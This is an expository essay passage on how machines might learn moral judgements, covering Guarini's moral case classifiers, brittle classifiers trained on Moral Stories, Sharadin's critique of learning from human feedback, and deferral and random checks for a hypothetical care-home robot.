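Guarini trained a later network, the Moral Case Classifier, on 59 cases and tested it on 267 more. The network received each case one phrase at a time and kept a record of its earlier processing as a kind of working memory. Training went much better when the network had to classify the case at each stage of the description instead of only at the end. Some networks that failed to learn from complete cases succeeded when trained this way.

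Guarini connected this work with Paul Churchland's view of how brains and networks store knowledge. On this view, a network represents each case as a point in a space with many dimensions, and training moves the points until cases that need the same verdict lie near each other. A prototype is roughly the centre of such a cluster. Someone with moral knowledge has a well-organised space and recognises a new case by its position, without consulting a rule. Churchland's essay *Rules* begins by questioning a textbook's definition of morality as a set of fundamental rules, and it treats moral knowledge as closer to a skill.

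The robot mistakenly placed the practised lowering in the middle of the cluster of falls because the dimensions it used did not separate them. New examples can move the boundary between clusters, but only along dimensions the network can compute from its input.

Nearness also depends on how one measures it. Suppose a new case lies four units from the centre of each of two clusters. If cases in the first cluster typically lie about four units from its centre, and cases in the second about one unit, the new case fits the first much better. Guarini used a measure that takes this spread into account. With it he could argue that killing someone to free oneself from an imposed burden, which the network classed as impermissible, might still be more like the permissible cases. Designers could use such a conflict to identify verdicts to review, but not to decide which way to change them.

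In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) doubts that neural networks support Dancy's kind of particularism, and the later paper argues that contributory standards usefully describe the classifier's behaviour. A contributory standard specifies only whether a feature counts for or against an act. Killing, for example, counts against an act even if self-defence outweighs it. Guarini's networks therefore look more like evidence for a middle position, on which some standards exist but no short rule settles every case. The evidence also covers only part of the process, because the inputs were phrases such as "kills", so people had already turned events into morally relevant features.

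Later systems learned from far more text, but at least one had learned less than its score suggested. *Moral Stories* is a collection of 12,000 short descriptions of actions that follow or break a norm. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, a project for a course on AI safety, examined classifiers trained on it that were initially 99.8% accurate. Changing as few as three to five words in a way that also changed the correct verdict lowered accuracy to as low as 51%, about the same as guessing between two verdicts. Adding wording that hinted at a verdict lowered it to 77%. This is the test for tracking described earlier, applied to text, and the classifiers failed it despite a training set hundreds of times larger than Guarini's.

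### Where corrections come from

To learn that an old correlation no longer holds, a robot needs a verdict that does not depend on that correlation. It cannot use its own outputs, because they do depend on it. For example, if a carer stood back to let a resident practise, the robot would label the scene as neglect, train on that label and become more confident in the mistake. So far, people have provided the independent verdicts.

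A robot can correct some of its mistakes without a moral judgement. A resident who lowered herself on purpose may be back on her feet a minute later, while one who fell is more likely to stay down or have a bruise the next day. A robot could use such outcomes to learn which drops were falls. But no later event shows in the same way that an unwanted grip was wrong. The resident may protest, but people also protest at injections they need. She may also keep quiet because she depends on the carer.

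In *Morality first?*, Sharadin (2024) sees the same limit in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The method works only as well as people judge value. Sharadin contrasts a device that weighs objects with one that can acquire any opinion about how heavy they are. The second device may be right about every object, but only because somebody else has weighed them. Frank and Klincewicz's worry about checking a moral microscope therefore also applies to training one.

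It is less clear that this sets robots apart from people. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle describes two ways children learn norms. They notice what people regularly do, and learn from how strongly others react which departures are serious. They also learn by being shown and told, which is necessary for norms against things nobody does. Both methods depend on other people. Malle thinks robots could use them too, perhaps by watching films with some human help. He also thinks a robot with one role in one place would have far fewer norms to learn.

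Taylor Olson accepts that people must rely on one another's testimony to keep up with changing social norms, but argues that an agent should grasp some basic moral norms without such evidence. A system that learns only from what people do and say will produce ethical outputs only if it happens to receive good inputs. Olson therefore proposes giving such systems "moral guard rails". These would protect the care-home robot from some bad labels, but a person would have to choose them, so people would still be supplying the correction at an earlier stage.

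A child who grows up among cruel adults is also unlucky in the inputs they get, but people usually have several sources of correction, which can conflict. Alice's friendship with her neighbours contradicted what she had learned from scripture, and Tolstoy's horror contradicted his theory of progress. People also find out what it is like to be held against their will, and can ask someone why an act was wrong. The robot in the example has only one source, the raters, so no such conflict can arise. People depend on others too, but the robot's dependence on a single group is a defect, which designers could reduce by adding complaints from residents, reports from inspectors and the views of former staff.

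The robot could also check its own verdicts for conflicts, as people do when they reflect. If it approved of a grip at breakfast and condemned an identical one at bath time, with no relevant difference between the two cases, at least one verdict would be wrong, but the robot couldn't tell which from the conflict alone.

### What more data leaves open

Designers who collect more moral labels still have to decide which ones are correct. A program that looks for cancer in scans can learn from cases in which a biopsy later settled the diagnosis, but there is no comparable test for moral labels. Moral theories can't play that role because philosophers disagree about which one is true. Whoever assembles the training set therefore has to make a moral decision about whose judgements to include and which to throw out as prejudiced.

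A large collection of moral judgements can also make the majority's mistakes look authoritative. In many places, the first people to condemn slavery were a small minority. A system trained to match their contemporaries' judgements would have treated their views as noise, and adding more contemporaries to the sample would have made it more confident that the minority was wrong. Moral progress sometimes requires departing from past judgements, which this kind of training penalises.

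The argument is a convincing reason to think that data alone cannot be enough, but it does not make every label suspect. Nearly everyone agrees that a carer should not slap a resident for spilling her tea, and it is reasonable to train a robot on labels that almost all informed people agree on. Human carers also have no moral equivalent of a biopsy to check their judgments against, yet their managers still expect them to learn from clear cases. The argument is strongest where the raters disagree, or where they agree because they share an interest or a prejudice.

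Sharadin's main argument applies even if every label is correct. Most attempts to build systems that respond to values begin with moral values and leave others, such as humour, prudence and good manners, for later. He thinks this order makes sense only if morality is more important than other kinds of value, the methods developed for it transfer to the others, and values affect one another mainly by outweighing each other. He gives reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

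The last of these, in which one value strengthens or weakens another, matters most for learning. A joke may be funnier because its target is a thoroughly bad person, or less funny because everybody loves the target. If values only outweighed each other, a robot could learn each kind separately and then learn how to balance them. But Sharadin argues that a system could not represent what is bad about a piece of mockery without also representing how funny it was. Suppose a carer teases a resident about her terrible singing. A robot that had learned only about cruelty might classify this as an insult, though the two have joked about it for years and she would miss it if he stopped.

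On this view, training a robot first on commonsense moral judgements would distort even its grasp of morality, and Sharadin adds that standard benchmarks are badly suited to detecting the distortion. This seems right where a test uses the same kind of label as the training. But his claim depends on values interacting in this holistic way, which he does not try to prove. He argues only that the view is respectable and risky for developers to ignore. He admits that his alternative, learning about every kind of value at once, would need far more data. Even a complete account of the values at stake would not settle how to respond to them, so developers would have to make that choice themselves or offer it openly to users.

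The distortion probably matters less for a robot that watches for falls than for one that judges conversations, because whether to catch a falling resident seldom depends on how funny something is.

### Learning the states in between

Besides adding examples, designers can change what the robot learns. They could, for example, train it to detect morally relevant states, such as falling, pain and consent, and then to learn how verdicts depend on those states.

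Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, defend a version of this for decisions about kidney transplants. They first consider a system that learns from people's own words, with perhaps 1,000 participants each describing 100 moral problems and judging another 100 written by others. Nobody would tell the system which words mattered, so it would have to check whether even the difference between "a" and "the" predicted a verdict. It would need an enormous amount of data, and it could not give reasons that people would recognise as reasons. They prefer to use surveys to find out which features people consider morally relevant, and to let the machine learn how those features combine.

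The residents' practice sessions show the advantage of this approach. The moral rule in the calculation remained correct, because a carer still acts wrongly by holding a resident who isn't falling or by not holding one who is. The error came from using dropping hips as a proxy for falling. A robot with a separate fall detector could correct the detector from what happens afterwards, without new moral labels. Its designers could also see which part had gone wrong.

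Separate detectors add up their errors, however. If the robot misreads holding in 5% of scenes and falling in another 5%, independently, its verdict is wrong whenever it misreads exactly one of them:

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, or 9.5% of scenes

Consent is also harder to learn than falling. A resident who has agreed under pressure may get up, smile and say nothing, so later events may not reveal the mistake. Choosing the features also requires moral judgement. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surveys, many people wanted a patient's record of violent crime to affect who got a kidney, while others consider this unfair. Still, learning intermediate states limits the need for moral judgement to a few places where people can inspect it, so it is a better response to the practice sessions than adding more recordings.

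### Values from a robot's own experience

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, hope to do without the raters. Their robot would have a simulated physiology, with internal variables to regulate and artificial hormones, so that events could be good or bad for the robot itself. It would then learn what is good or bad for others by observing their reactions. The proposal is for a design, and it relies on a simple model of emotion, in which the value of an emotional state is:

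V = hope − fear + relief − frustration

Relief follows when a feared event does not happen, and frustration follows when a hoped-for event does not happen. After each event, the value of the robot's new state is the value of what happened minus the value of what it expected. If the robot expected something worth −0.8 and nothing happened, its new state has a value of 0 − (−0.8) = 0.8, which is relief.

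Suppose the robot sees one person hit another and detects a cry of pain. It lowers the value it assigns to hitting, as it would if it had caused the cry itself by hitting someone. It may also lower the value it assigns to the person who did the hitting. After enough such scenes, it would avoid hitting people and might step in when others hit someone, though nobody had labelled hitting as wrong.

Balkenius and colleagues cite evidence that people draw moral conclusions from simple physical cues. In one experiment, participants watched animations in which a cylinder was the agent, a cone was the victim and a fireball did the harm. The experimenters varied factors such as force, contact and the distance the objects travelled, and participants chose which of two scenes was more severe. A model based on those factors predicted 80% of their choices. This is some of the best evidence that physical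 properties can guide moral judgement, but the animations left out most of what makes the care home difficult, including medical history and consent.

By learning from people's reactions, the robot could correct itself without relying on anyone's considered verdict. But reactions are also only a proxy for moral properties. A resident may cry out when a carer turns her in bed to prevent pressure sores, and the robot would learn to count turning against the carer. If another resident had stopped complaining because complaining never helped, the robot would learn that her treatment was harmless. Its own body would not help it correct these errors, because nothing that happens to its battery or motors resembles being washed by a stranger.

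Another part of the proposal deals with some of these cases. The robot would infer people's goals by working out which goal would have produced the movement it observed, and then determine whether an action helped or hindered them. If a resident's movements fitted the goal of reaching the floor, a carer who grabbed her would be hindering her, and the robot could judge the practice session correctly. It would still need to distinguish someone who wants to reach the floor from someone whose collapse looks controlled, and to recognise when stopping people from reaching their goals is justified, as it may be when a confused resident is heading for a busy road.

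### Asking a person

A robot could also ask a person to judge unfamiliar cases. When the hoist arrives, the robot could report that the scene resembles nothing in its training and ask a member of staff for a verdict, which could then be used as a training label.

Deferral works only if the robot can tell that a case is unfamiliar. Suppose the robot would misjudge 100 of 1,000 scenes, all of them practice sessions. If it asks for help with half of those and with 5% of the other 900, it asks 95 questions, and correct answers reduce its errors from 100 to 50. But a practised lowering looks much like an ordinary fall, so the robot might ask about only five of the 100 and stay confidently wrong about the other 95. Deferral therefore works well for the hoist but badly when a familiar cue has a new meaning.

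There may also be no time to ask. A falling person reaches the floor before a nurse can answer a question, so a robot that could catch her would need a default. Catching her is probably the better default, because an interrupted exercise does less harm than a fracture. But that is a moral judgement too, and the designers have to make it in advance. A robot that only reviews scenes and reports to staff can wait for an answer.

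Sharadin is pessimistic about leaving all evaluation to a human controller. He argues that systems which learn this way are too hard to inspect for anyone to be sure they will keep following instructions. That is a reason for caution about any robot strong enough to hold someone, whichever remedy its designers choose.

Random checks could find some of the mistakes that the robot has no reason to ask about. If one scene in ten involves a practice session, the chance that a random sample includes none is about 12% for 20 scenes (0.9²⁰) and about 0.5% for 50. A reviewer of 50 scenes would therefore almost certainly find the problem, even if the robot had reported complete confidence in every verdict. The reviewer should not be the carer in the recording, and would need to ask the resident what she had wanted.
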